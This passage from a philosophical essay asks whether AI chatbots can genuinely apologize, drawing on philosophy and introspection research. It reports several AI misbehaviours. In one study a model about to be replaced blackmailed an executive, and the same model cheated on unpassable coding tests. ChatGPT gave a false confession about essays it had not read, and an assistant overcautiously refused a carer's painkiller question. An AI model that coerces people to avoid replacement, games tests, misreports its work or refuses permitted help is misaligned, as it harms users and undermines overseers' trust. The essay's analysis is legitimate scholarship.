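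Google's Gemini wrote a story about a surgeon it described as a "tall, lean man", and the user asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man. Gemini replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologized for perpetuating a stereotype. This is what an embarrassed, well-meaning person would say, and nothing suggests that Gemini had examined its own workings and found a subconscious bias there.

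Magnus and colleagues conclude that chatbots tend to apologize because a user has complained, whether or not the complaint has any basis. How often this happens would have to be measured. They compare the chatbots to a person who apologizes to everyone about everything to smooth things over. Such apologies may be a form of deference, but nobody would give them much weight. In an earlier version of the paper, Magnus and colleagues added that a chatbot does not even want to smooth things over and has no social position from which to defer to anyone.

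### Calling someone out

Magnus and colleagues base their argument about speech on Austin's idea that saying "I apologize" performs an act. An umpire who calls a player out puts the player out, but a spectator who shouts the same word does not, even if he is right about the play. Similarly, a chatbot might have true beliefs about its mistakes and still lack what they call the "agency and social standing" to apologize for them.

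This argument is weaker than it seems, because a machine can take part in a performative act if people choose to give it the right position. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) describes a case, borrowed from other philosophers, in which an AI system issues traffic fines for a police department. The system has no feelings about speeding, but the fine is valid because the department backs it. Unlike calling a player out, apologizing doesn't require an official role, but the speaker must be the one who did the wrong.

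The more serious difficulty is that an apology is about oneself. Magnus and colleagues point out that when you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot has learned from text in which people say "I" about themselves, not about the chatbot. It can therefore produce "I should have answered you" without having any belief about itself.

The philosopher John Perry has a well-known example of what a first-person belief adds. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realized he was the shopper. He had believed all along that someone was spilling sugar, but he didn't stop and deal with his own sack until he thought "it's me."

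An apology needs the second kind of belief, a first-person one. An assistant might represent that the assistant in a certain conversation ought to have answered the carer's question about the painkiller, but that would be like knowing that some shopper has a torn sack without realizing that you are the shopper. Magnus and colleagues first called it "implausible" that chatbots could have genuinely first-person beliefs. In the revised paper they say, more cautiously, that it is "difficult to see how" they could, which leaves more room for evidence.

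### Whether chatbots assert or believe anything

If chatbots have no beliefs, they have none about themselves. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with assertion, the act of stating something as true.

A sentence can be meaningful even if no one is asserting it. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings because of the conventions of the language, even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions. On their view, "I was wrong" has its usual meaning when a chatbot outputs it, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it.

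Williams and Bayne note that chatbots are useful largely because what they produce is often true, and that they switch between stating, asking, warning and telling stories. Unlike a talking clock, chatbots also defend their statements when challenged, give reasons and retract what turns out to be unsupported. But it is doubtful whether chatbots fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, or can follow what their listeners are thinking.

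Williams and Bayne treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do something similar, though with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. As evidence of belief-like states, they cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found a pattern in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along that pattern made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

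*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many leading theories of belief and desire imply that "language agents" can have both. These are programs that combine a language model with written records of their goals, plans and observations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a language model's beliefs are much less stable than a person's or an animal's. They change easily with the context, and a model will often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. This is a particular problem for apology, because an assistant hardly believes it did wrong if it would abandon that view as soon as someone told the story differently.

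Magnus and colleagues are "less sanguine" than Williams and Bayne. They quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warned in 2023 that chatbots create a compelling illusion of a thinking creature but are "fundamentally not like ourselves". Chatbots are surely unlike us, but that doesn't settle whether they have beliefs. Acme isn't like us either, and there is a respectable argument that it has beliefs.

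The better reply is that an apology requires more than assertion. Even if Williams and Bayne are right that a chatbot can more or less assert that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it doesn't follow that the chatbot can more or less apologize, because an apology requires a view of oneself and a belief about Madrid doesn't.

Williams and Bayne's example of a toddler suggests that chatbots might be capable of a "proto-apology", though they don't discuss this. Small children say sorry before they can fully mean it, usually because a parent tells them to. But parents accept this largely as practice. Nobody thinks a two-year-old's "sorry" settles a serious wrong, so even if chatbots can do as much, the carer would have little reason to be satisfied.

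### Whether a model can tell what it did

Researchers have been testing whether language models know anything about themselves since at least 2022, when one group studied whether models could predict if they knew the answer to a question. Many of the more recent experiments involve a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The most direct test of the first-person premise is in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's message, or as a system message, which normally contains the operator's instructions. Of 25 models, 13 internally represented the text differently when it appeared as their own message. Seven of these could also identify the text as their own when asked, while none of the other 12 could. One model, Qwen3.8-27B,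 claimed its own messages with a probability of 77% and other messages with a probability of at most 7%.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark. When they removed it from the model's own message, the model stopped claiming the message as its own. When they added it to a user's message, the model became more likely to claim that message, though the size of the effect varied widely.

Some of the models also played a guessing game much like Perry's supermarket example. A message states that its writer has chosen a secret number. If the model wrote the message, it should invite the user to guess, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. Nobody asks the model who wrote the message, so it has to work out whether it is "the writer" and act accordingly. In every combination of model and instructions that passed a preliminary check, editing the mark changed the model's role in at least one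 of the predicted directions.

Some chatbots, then, do more with "I" than repeat it. But the mark follows the label that the conversation gives a message. The models in this study identified messages as their own by that label, and had not necessarily written them. Twelve of the 25 models had no mark, and neither a model's size nor its score on a science test did much to explain whether it had one.

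In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, asked the company's Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, then forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test but first planted the concept of bread in the model's activations while it was reading the sentence. The model now denied less often that it had meant to say the word. Sometimes it said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the forced answer. So the model's answer about whether it had meant to say the word depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

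Lindsey calls the share of disavowals the "apology rate", though "that was an accident" is closer to an excuse than an apology. Still, whether someone meant to do something greatly affects what they should apologize for, and here the model's answer drew on some trace of what it had been about to say. The same experiment shows that a researcher can easily mislead the model. In a related test, the best models detected and correctly named a planted concept only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey says that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

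### Apples

Several later studies suggest that even these successes may show less than they appear to. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test for planted concepts on models whose internals outside researchers can examine. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported this as tampering with their activations, and neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when asked to. The models may therefore have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it.

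In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted 821 concepts in two large models. One, a Qwen model, detected a planted concept 54% of the time but identified it correctly only 14% of the time, even with the most favourable placement for each task. Three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential 1977 theory of human introspection, which holds that people can tell that something has happened in their minds and then invent a plausible account of what it was.

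Noticing a disturbance may not take much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The trained model was right 90% of the time. But a simple statistical classifier reading the activations of an untrained network could find the sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Because a simple classifier can detect the disturbance even in an untrained network, a model that detects it need not have much access to the rest of its own workings.

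If models generally know themselves this way, they can tell that something went wrong but make up what it was, so they will confess fluently to the wrong thing. Gemini's account of its subconscious may have been made up in the same way.

The evidence is more encouraging on whether a model can report the reasons for its choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for a hundred fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care about the noise and price of a washing machine. The model learned only from examples of the right choices and was never taught to describe the preferences behind them. Partway through training, its choices were already good (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences), but its descriptions of what guided them were poor (0.25). Later, the choices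 reached 0.92 and the descriptions 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their preferences. In the more accurate model, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for describing. This is roughly what we want from a driver who says "I wasn't looking". The statement should be true, and he should be making it because he wasn't looking. However, the models' preferences were those of invented shoppers, and the models described them accurately only under particular training conditions.

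The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on whether models have special access to their own states mixed. In one study it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

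Some models can identify their own messages and act on that knowledge, and some of their reports depend on the states they describe. This weakens the claim that a chatbot's "I" only repeats the way people use the word, though it doesn't show that a model can believe it has wronged someone. Whether the claim is true is now an empirical question, and the answer differs from model to model.

### A change of heart

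Even a chatbot with perfect self-knowledge might lack what Magnus and colleagues call moral agency. They rely on Hieronymi's idea that a victim who accepts an apology ratifies the offender's change of heart. This requires an offender who is accountable, recognizes the victim as someone with a claim, and can change on purpose. They argue that chatbots can't make plans or sustain long relationships, partly because many retain nothing from a conversation after the user closes the window.

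They add that a chatbot that apologizes might later do better without having had a change of heart. Suppose Copilot answers the $130 question correctly next month because Microsoft has improved its search tool. It would be odd to say that Copilot had kept its word. A person's regret produces the apology and also helps to prevent the next offence, whereas Copilot's apology would be unrelated to its improvement.

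This is the best argument in the paper, but it depends on how the system works. An engineer could build an assistant that recorded its mistakes and checked the record before answering similar questions. Its judgment that it had been wrong would then produce both the apology and the better conduct. Magnus and colleagues could reply that this is still only a mechanism, but Björnsson and Hess would say that the same mechanism in a company amounts to something like guilt.

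Another worry about accountability is harder to fix through engineering. Williams and Bayne report an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for getting things wrong. This requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds well to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it.

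Williams and Bayne answer that chatbots meet some of these conditions, which is enough for proto-assertion, and that losing credibility isn't really bad for toddlers either. Their reply seems right about assertion, since a statement can be useful to the listener even if the speaker has nothing to lose. It works less well for apology, which on Helmreich's account gives the victim a right to hold the offender to it. If nothing matters to the offender, holding it to an apology is like pressing the thermometer's button. A company is a better candidate for being held to an apology, because it has profits and contracts to lose even if it has no feelings.

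### Pretending that it is sorry

People might treat a chatbot's words as an apology without believing that they are one. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed a similar account of assertion, in which people who talk to chatbots are engaged in a kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues consider whether this account could be extended to a "quasi-apology", an output that users pretend is an apology.

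They compare two ways of pretending. A friend who wants to show you something in the night sky tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there. Neither of you believes in a giant hunter, but the pretence directs your attention to real stars. A child who climbs on the couch and calls it a fire engine is interested in the imagined fire engine, and a bathtub would do as well as the couch.

Pretending that a chatbot asserts things is like using Orion. If the chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the user can treat this as testimony, check it if necessary, and learn something about Spain. But if the user pretends that the chatbot apologizes, they get only a richer fiction in which it has regrets, as when playing on the couch.

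Such fictions are harmless in a game, where a character might apologize to your character for stealing. But if it apologized to you, the player, for forgetting your birthday, you would have to pretend that it had some attitude toward you, and Magnus and colleagues can't see what this would achieve outside the game. They also don't accept that companion chatbots are just games. Replika, one of the best known, is advertised as "the AI companion who cares", which invites people to take the caring literally.

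Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's account even for assertion, because it leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator. This objection matters little to Magnus and colleagues' case, since they accept the account only for the sake of argument. A more serious problem for them is that apologies usually contain assertions. If an assistant says "I'm sorry, the figure I gave you was wrong", the user learns that the figure was wrong. Magnus and colleagues can answer that the user would have learned this without the words "I'm sorry".

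### An apology that tracked the error

The paper makes an exception for a chatbot that apologizes more profusely for graver mistakes and refuses to apologize when it has made none, because users could tell from its apologies whether something had gone wrong and how much it mattered. The earlier version said that pretending a chatbot's apologies were sincere was a distraction, "especially" for chatbots without these abilities. The revised version drops that word, so the objection now applies only to such chatbots.

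The argument against quasi-apology would therefore fail for a chatbot that met this standard. Taking its apologies seriously would be like using Orion to find a star. The carer could learn from the assistant's reply that refusing to answer had been a mistake, not just that the carer had complained.

But this concession does less to show that chatbots can apologize than it may seem to. A smoke alarm that rang louder for bigger fires would also be informative, and so would an assistant that rated its mistakes from one to ten. Jack answered every question Jill asked about the secret he had given away, and she was still waiting for an apology. A chatbot that accurately reports its errors is in roughly the same position as Jack, because it has given information without apologizing.

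Magnus and colleagues make a second concession that weakens their case more. They allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it would avoid similar errors. This would be a reason to rely on the chatbot in future, and if the signal was credible because the chatbot's own judgment of its mistake would guide what it did next, it would begin to look like a commitment. They insist that such a system would still not feel remorse or take responsibility, and they doubt that it could share a commitment to a moral principle. But this reply depends on what remorse and commitment are, and they haven't argued for a particular view of either. A functionalist would ask what else the system would have to do to count as having them.

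They also allow that, as chatbots improve, the benefits of elaborate apologies may outweigh the risk that users will misunderstand them. This is consistent with thinking the apologies aren't genuine, since an apology can be useful without being what it appears to be.

### Whether it is bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, deliberately avoids the truth. Many writers have applied Frankfurt's definition to chatbots, which can state invented facts and real ones in the same confident tone.

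Magnus and colleagues think Frankfurt's definition of bullshit fits apologies badly. Apologies are sincere or insincere rather than accurate or inaccurate, so it makes no sense to accuse someone of not caring whether their apology is true. They also consider a definition by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, which locates bullshit in the content of what someone says, but it doesn't help because the same sentences could be a perfectly good apology from a person. They could stretch Frankfurt's definition to cover indifference to the moral record, meaning who did what to whom, or to whether the apology succeeds. They leave the choice of word open, though they are happy to call chatbot apologies bullshit informally.

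They give up on Frankfurt too quickly. The admissions that come with "I'm sorry" are true or false, even if "I'm sorry" itself may be neither. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised essays it had not opened and attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. When she challenged it, it replied, "I owe you a full, honest response here," and then explained that it could usually read the essays she had posted on one website but had trouble with another. In fact it hadn't read her essays on either site.

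This confession was contrite in tone, detailed and false, which makes it a good example of what Frankfurt had in mind. His definition fits an apology's account of what happened, but not its expression of remorse, where the problem is that there may be no one who feels any.

### What a better chatbot would change

The premises about forgetting and apologizing on demand describe only some of the chatbots of 2024. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that some versions could already draw on earlier conversations. Memory may not be enough to make a chatbot the same wrongdoer from one week to the next, but a general argument against machine apology can't rest on a lack of memory if users can switch memory on. It also can't rest on a tendency to give in to complaints, which better training could presumably reduce.

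The premise about first-person attitudes is different because its requirement applies to any speaker. An apology is defective if the speaker, whether a person or a machine, doesn't know that they were the one who did it. Only the claim that chatbots fail to meet this requirement could be revised, and the experiments of 2026 have already weakened it.

The argument about echoing also raises a lasting problem of evidence. Any system trained on human writing will have learned from countless apologies, and it could reproduce their tone and detail whether or not it had anything like regret. As its writing improves, its apologies become weaker evidence of regret. The carer therefore can't learn much about the assistant by reading its apology more closely, and would learn more from how it was built and what it does the next time someone asks.

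Having nothing at stake would be an obstacle to apologizing for any system, however accurate or well behaved. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to overcome it, a system would probably need to be conscious, or at least to care about something in itself or in the world. They see little reason to think that the chatbots they considered were conscious or cared about anything, but they do not say that a machine never could be or do so.

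## The case that an AI system could meet some of the conditions

Engineers have mostly set consciousness aside and asked what a machine would have to do to apologize. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologizing machines, names three abilities. The system must attribute fault, which means working out how its behaviour went against what the user needed. It must explain what caused that behaviour, and adapt by repairing the harm or acting differently in future. If nobody has complained, it must also detect that something went wrong.

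Remorse isn't among these abilities. Harland and colleagues list regret as one of twelve components of an apology, but admit that even after reading widely they can't say precisely what it consists of.

### The robot, the table and the cat

A year earlier, *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) had described a working example, a simulated robot that tidies a living room. The robot has to collect some rubbish and take it home, but the room's layout means that it can't do the job properly without either pushing a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. The researchers wanted this conflict so that the robot would have something to apologize for.

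The robot learned by trial and error over 4,000 runs. It scored 50 points for finishing the job and lost a point for every step. If it disturbed the table or the cat, it lost 50 points from a separate score kept for each. Because the three scores stayed separate, the robot could learn several ways of behaving, such as one that spared the table and another that spared the cat. A minimum, or threshold, for each score determined which one it used. The researchers then switched learning off.

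The robot still didn't know what the person in the room cared about. It found out by repeating a cycle that the researchers call Act-Assess-Apologise:

1. **Act.** The robot makes its next move according to its current priorities.
2. **Assess.** It checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for anything undesirable that began at that same step, such as running over the cat's tail, and takes the blame for it.
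3. **Apologise.** It fills in a template that names the harm and promises to avoid it. It also raises the threshold for that harm, which can make it choose a different route.

In one of the two room layouts, this worked very well for a user who cared only about the cat. Over 80 trials of ten runs each, the robot apologized 78 times, about once per trial. After that it almost always left the cat alone and moved the table instead, which this user didn't mind.

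Magnus and colleagues objected that a chatbot's later improvement would be unrelated to its apology. But in this robot, the same judgment that it has upset the user produces both the apology and the new route. The robot doesn't need retraining to make the change, and it usually does what it promised.

### What the robot leaves out

The robot learns what a user objects to, but it has no representation of hurting a cat as wrong. If a user cares only about the table, the robot will run over the cat's tail to protect the table and never apologize. Kureha criticized apologies that reduce a wrong to the victim's perception of it, and this robot's apologies are based only on that perception.

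It also assigns blame based on coincidence. That is fairly safe in the simulation, because the robot can always tell whether the user is upset and nothing else upsets them. In a real living room, someone might frown at a text message just as the robot nudged the table, and the robot could wrongly blame the nudge. Even in the simulation, the robot did badly in the other layout with the user who minded about the cat, with an accuracy between 8% and 29% in the settings where it apologized at all. Harland and colleagues suggest that a better system could ask the user whether an apology was justified.

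The robot's capacity for reform is limited too, because it only switches between routes it already knows. When the user cared about both the table and the cat, the robot in the first layout ran over the cat and apologized on every run, for a total of 800 apologies, the maximum possible. It repeats the offence like the man who shouts every Friday and grovels every Saturday, but its apologies are more honest than his. If it has already made something a priority and still fails, it is programmed to say that it cannot improve any further.

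In the second layout, the robot sometimes avoided upsetting the user by not doing its job, for example by repeating a pointless action until the run ended. Harland and colleagues call this desirable when doing the job would cause serious harm. But not helping can also be harmful, as the carer found when the assistant refused to discuss painkillers.

### If a company can be guilty

The philosophical argument starts from Björnsson and Hess's functionalist case for corporate guilt. If their reasoning works for a corporation, it should also work for a machine.

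The tidying robot has crude versions of two items on their list. It takes itself to be at fault and changes its behaviour as a result. It doesn't return to the matter later, and its apology does nothing to repair the harm. A more capable system could do both by keeping a record of its mistakes, rereading it before similar work, and spending time putting things right. It might also accept closer supervision. If it did this because it judged itself to be at fault, and not because contrition pleases customers, it would match Acme on most points. A functionalist who called Acme guilty would then need a reason to deny that the machine was guilty too.

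The obvious reason is that Acme consists of people who have feelings. This matters a great deal to Cohen and LeBar, who think the feelings of a company's people can sometimes count as the company's own. Their defence doesn't extend to the assistant. An engineer who trained it may be mortified about the carer's night, but she isn't part of it in the way an executive is part of Mitsubishi. She could apologize on her own behalf, or perhaps on her employer's.

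Björnsson and Hess can't easily exclude machines for the same reason, because they say Acme could be guilty even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. But besides feeling guilty on a company's behalf, employees notice when its plans are wrong. Someone at Acme will probably be horrified by a plan that would poison the river, whatever the official priorities are. Paul Russell worried that an agent without feelings might lose sight of moral considerations, and a company has some protection against this because its people can't help seeing them. An AI system has no people inside it, but it has learned from the writing of people who did see such considerations. Experiments would have to test whether that gives it the same protection.

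Shoemaker's objection to corporate remorse applies at least as strongly to an AI assistant. If he is right that BP can't see an oil spill as a fisherman does, a better record of mistakes won't enable the assistant to see the night as the carer did.

### The use of blaming a machine

People often apologize because someone has blamed them, which raises the question of whether blaming an AI system has any point. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that it does. They consider only systems that have at least simple forms of belief and desire and can act on them, and they assume that many such systems already exist. They then ask which of the useful things blame does among people it could still do when directed at these systems.

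They rule out retribution, because blame doesn't seem able to hurt an AI system. They also doubt that there is anything good about making the guilty suffer. But blame could change the system's behaviour, either by prompting someone to reprogram it or by giving it something to learn from. They suggest this might work even better than it does with people, since a system that has learned from blame won't give in to temptation, and a well-programmed one won't try to blame somebody else. Llama's excuses about copyright suggest that some chatbots don't yet meet this standard.

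Blame can also help people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and draws up the staff plan for a large house. It does this well for a long time, then starts to prioritize searching for online bargains, and the household begins to quarrel. The owners of the house stop relying on it, much as they would have with the butler. Altehenger and Menges answer the objection that a butler is human by pointing out that donors also withdraw their trust from a charity. In case someone objects that a charity consists of humans, they add that people also change how they treat a pet that harms them.

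Altehenger and Menges's remaining examples involve a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, people can protest, start a discussion about what is acceptable, and show one another that they care about pedestrians. The car doesn't have to understand any of this. Altehenger and Menges compare blaming it to condemning American slaveholders who died long ago.

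Some of these uses have little to do with apology. People have good reason to condemn dead slaveholders, for example, even though dead slaveholders can't apologize. Changing behaviour and managing relationships are more relevant because they depend on how the system responds. If the butler's replacement recognized that it had neglected the staff plan and restored its old priorities, its owners would have some reason to rely on it again.

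The car also fits Hieronymi's idea that a wrong continues to imply that the victim may be treated that way until someone renounces it. The car's software still gives pedestrians' safety little weight, and will do so until somebody changes it.

Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, and that other reasons may outweigh it. For example, blaming the machine can let its designers or their company off too easily. Altehenger and Menges accept that people should sometimes blame only the company. Their argument also does not settle whether an AI system could ever *deserve* blame. That question matters more for an apology, because someone who accepts blame admits that they deserve it.

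### Doing wrong without being responsible

Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), uses the example of someone called Tommy who has destroyed a house. We can't say whether Tommy did wrong until we know whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler asks what follows if Tommy is an AI system.

Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent: those whose actions can be morally wrong, and full moral agents, which can also be morally responsible for their actions. Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, so an AI system could have it in principle. But the thesis concludes that existing systems don't have it, because they lack mental states (and therefore can't act intentionally), moral understanding, and the capacity to respond to moral reasons.

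Semler's verdict contradicts Altehenger and Menges's assumption that many current systems have simple beliefs and desires. It covers the systems that existed by January 2025, both language models and the kind of trial-and-error systems that play games. Newer systems would need a fresh assessment against the same requirements.

An AI system that could do wrong without being responsible for it could truthfully admit that it did wrong, but not that it was responsible. It would be offering an excuse, perhaps a perfectly good one, rather than an apology.

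Semler also argues that a machine that wasn't conscious couldn't fill certain roles in the moral community, even if it were fully responsible. Being sorry to someone like James Murphy may be one of those roles, though a user who has lost an afternoon's work to a machine's mistake may not need anyone to be sorry.

### A representation of guilt

There is now some evidence about what happens inside a language model when it writes emotional text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 words for emotions, including "guilty", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each about characters who felt that way. They averaged the model's internal activity as it processed each set of stories, then subtracted what the emotions had in common, which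 left a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The pattern for "guilty" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience" and "shame".

The researchers then strengthened or weakened a pattern to see how the model's behavior changed. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the rate rose to 72%, and when they weakened it, the rate fell to zero. In another test, the model was given programming tasks with tests it couldn't pass honestly. Going from the weakest to the strongest setting for "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Sometimes the model cheated while reasoning calmly and methodically, with no sign of desperation.

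The patterns matter to a functionalist because they changed what the model did, not just how emotional it sounded. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings affect the performance. Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" and says they don't show whether the model feels anything.

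They don't show remorse either. The experiments that Sofroniew and colleagues describe at length concern desperation, calm, anger and affection. The closest example to an apology is the model's reply to a user who complains that its last response was "completely unhelpful". The prompt contained no earlier response, but the model began by thanking the user for being direct and saying, "You're right to call that out." The pattern for "loving" rose just before the model replied, as it did for all eight prompts in that set. In other tests, strengthening this pattern made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. One example is weak evidence, but a chatbot's contrite tone may come more from something like affection than from anything like guilt.

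It is also unclear whose emotions the patterns represent, since the same ones are active when the model deals with its own character, a user or somebody in a story. They mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words at hand. The researchers looked for a lasting record of one character's emotional state and found nothing convincing. The lack of such a record doesn't necessarily rule out remorse, because remorseful people don't feel remorse every minute, and a model can retrieve the emotion from earlier in a conversation.

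*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains such findings by arguing that a system that predicts human writing needs a concept of guilt, just as it needs a concept of rain, and that altering the concept will change what the system writes. To show that an emotion was the system's own, researchers would have to find a pattern that depended on the system's own history. For guilt, this would presumably be a pattern that grew stronger when the system had made a mistake and stayed weak when an angry user falsely accused it of one.

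In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) set a different test. They point out that an emotion changes how a person deals with everything for a while. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and guilt moves people to repair what they have done. They see no such change in Claude, only a concept that influences the next words. They also argue that Claude's patterns are too consistent to be emotions, because the same emotion looks different in different human brains. This argument is weak by their own standard, since they say that an emotion needn't take any particular physical form.

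They accept that a group can have an emotion. When a group faces a threat, its attention narrows and its decisions speed up, even though no single body contains the group's fear. They say they would also accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like patterns produced similarly broad and lasting changes. But a frightened group is made up of frightened people and a language model is not, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Acme and a machine.

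An experiment on remorse could combine the two tests. Researchers could let a model make a real mistake, give it unrelated work, and then see whether the pattern for guilt led it to go back and fix the mistake. They could then suppress the pattern and see whether the repairs stopped. A positive result would be good evidence that the model had guilt in Björnsson and Hess's sense, though Shoemaker could still question whether the guilt was painful.

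### Which thing would be apologizing

The assistant told the carer, "I should have answered you." Here "I" could refer to the conversation, the trained model, the character that the model plays, or the whole product with its memory, whereas if a pharmacist had said this, "I" would clearly have referred to the pharmacist.

Suppose the carer goes back to the conversation from the night before. That conversation gave the refusal, so it can make some amends by answering the question now. But it can't retrain the model that produces it, so a promise to do better changes nothing in anyone else's conversation or in the carer's next one. If the carer complains in a new conversation, that conversation didn't give the refusal and is in the same position as the seven Mitsubishi executives, who joined the company long after the war.

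The trained model, the set of numbers that the developer produced by training, runs behind every conversation. It is a good candidate for the wrongdoer because its tendency to refuse would have shown up in any similar conversation that night, perhaps with thousands of other people. It also lasts until the developer retires it. But its numbers normally stay fixed while people are using it, so it can't reform itself. The developer may later use the carer's complaint to retrain it, but the decision to reform would then be the developer's. This would change if models could go on learning from blame, as Altehenger and Menges imagine.

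Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's novel. The character may outlast the model, since a developer can give the next model the same name and manner. In a sense, the character refused the carer, because its caution explains the refusal. However, a character in a novel can apologize only to other characters, and the carer is a real person who had a bad night. The character also can't rewrite itself, since that is up to the developer, who trains the model.

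The last candidate is the product, which includes the model, the character and any notes the system keeps about its users. After the carer's complaint, it might store a note that it refused a question about a prescribed painkiller and that the parent was in pain all night. A week later, it reads the note and answers a similar question. The product that refused still exists, and it now acts differently because of that refusal. It also resembles a company more closely than the other candidates do, because its records remain when the developer replaces the model, much as a company keeps its records when its staff change.

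| Candidate | Did it refuse the carer? | Does it last? | Can it reform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Yes, if the carer returns to the same one | Only while the carer continues it | Within that conversation |
| The trained model | Yes, and it would have refused others too | Until the developer retires it | Only if someone retrains it |
| The character | Only in the sense that refusing was in character | Perhaps through several models | Only if the developer changes it |
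| The product with memory | Yes | For as long as it keeps its notes | Yes, towards this carer |

### Memory and longer work

Memory therefore answers part of the objection that chatbots can't keep a promise, but it allows only a narrow reform. If the notes concern only one user, the next carer with the same question will get the same refusal. Like the robot, the product will have learned which users object to what it did, but not that it did anything wrong. It may also learn the wrong lesson, because it has only the carer's word that a doctor prescribed the painkiller, and someone planning to misuse the drug could get it to store the same note.

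A stored note is also weaker than a person's memory. The model reads it much as a person might read an old diary, and has to recognize that the "I" in it refers to the same system. Someone can edit the note or accidentally delete it. If the note is gone, the carer can still try to hold the product to its apology, as Helmreich thinks victims may, but the product will have no record of having made it.

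Agents that work on a task for days or weeks come closer to the ordinary human case, since the system that makes a mistake may still be working on the task when it discovers the mistake. Suppose an agent spends a month arranging nurses' visits to the dying parent. On Monday it cancels the wrong visit. On Tuesday it finds the mistake in its log, books another nurse, and tells the carer what it did and how it happened. For the rest of the month, it checks every cancellation against the log.

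This agent would have all the abilities that Harland and colleagues list, including detecting a failure without waiting for a complaint. It would also have made better amends than many people do. Nothing in its conduct would show that it minded what had happened, although a functionalist might reply that its careful checking was a kind of minding. Once the agent shut down at the end of the month, the carer could no longer hold it to any commitment. The log would still exist, but it would belong to the company that ran the agent.

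## The case that the developer should apologize, not the machine

If the log belongs to the company that ran the agent, perhaps the apology should come from the company too. Kureha thinks it should when something serious has gone wrong. He assumes that today's robots can't apologize on their own behalf, so he asks whether it is acceptable for the people behind them to make them say sorry.

### Where the blame goes

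Apologizing means accepting responsibility, and Kureha argues that robots have no responsibility to accept. Most accounts of responsibility require an agent to know what it is doing and to control it, or to take part in relationships between persons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that holding a robot responsible is pointless because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. If a robot apologizes, people may blame it a little and its developers and operators slightly less than they deserve.

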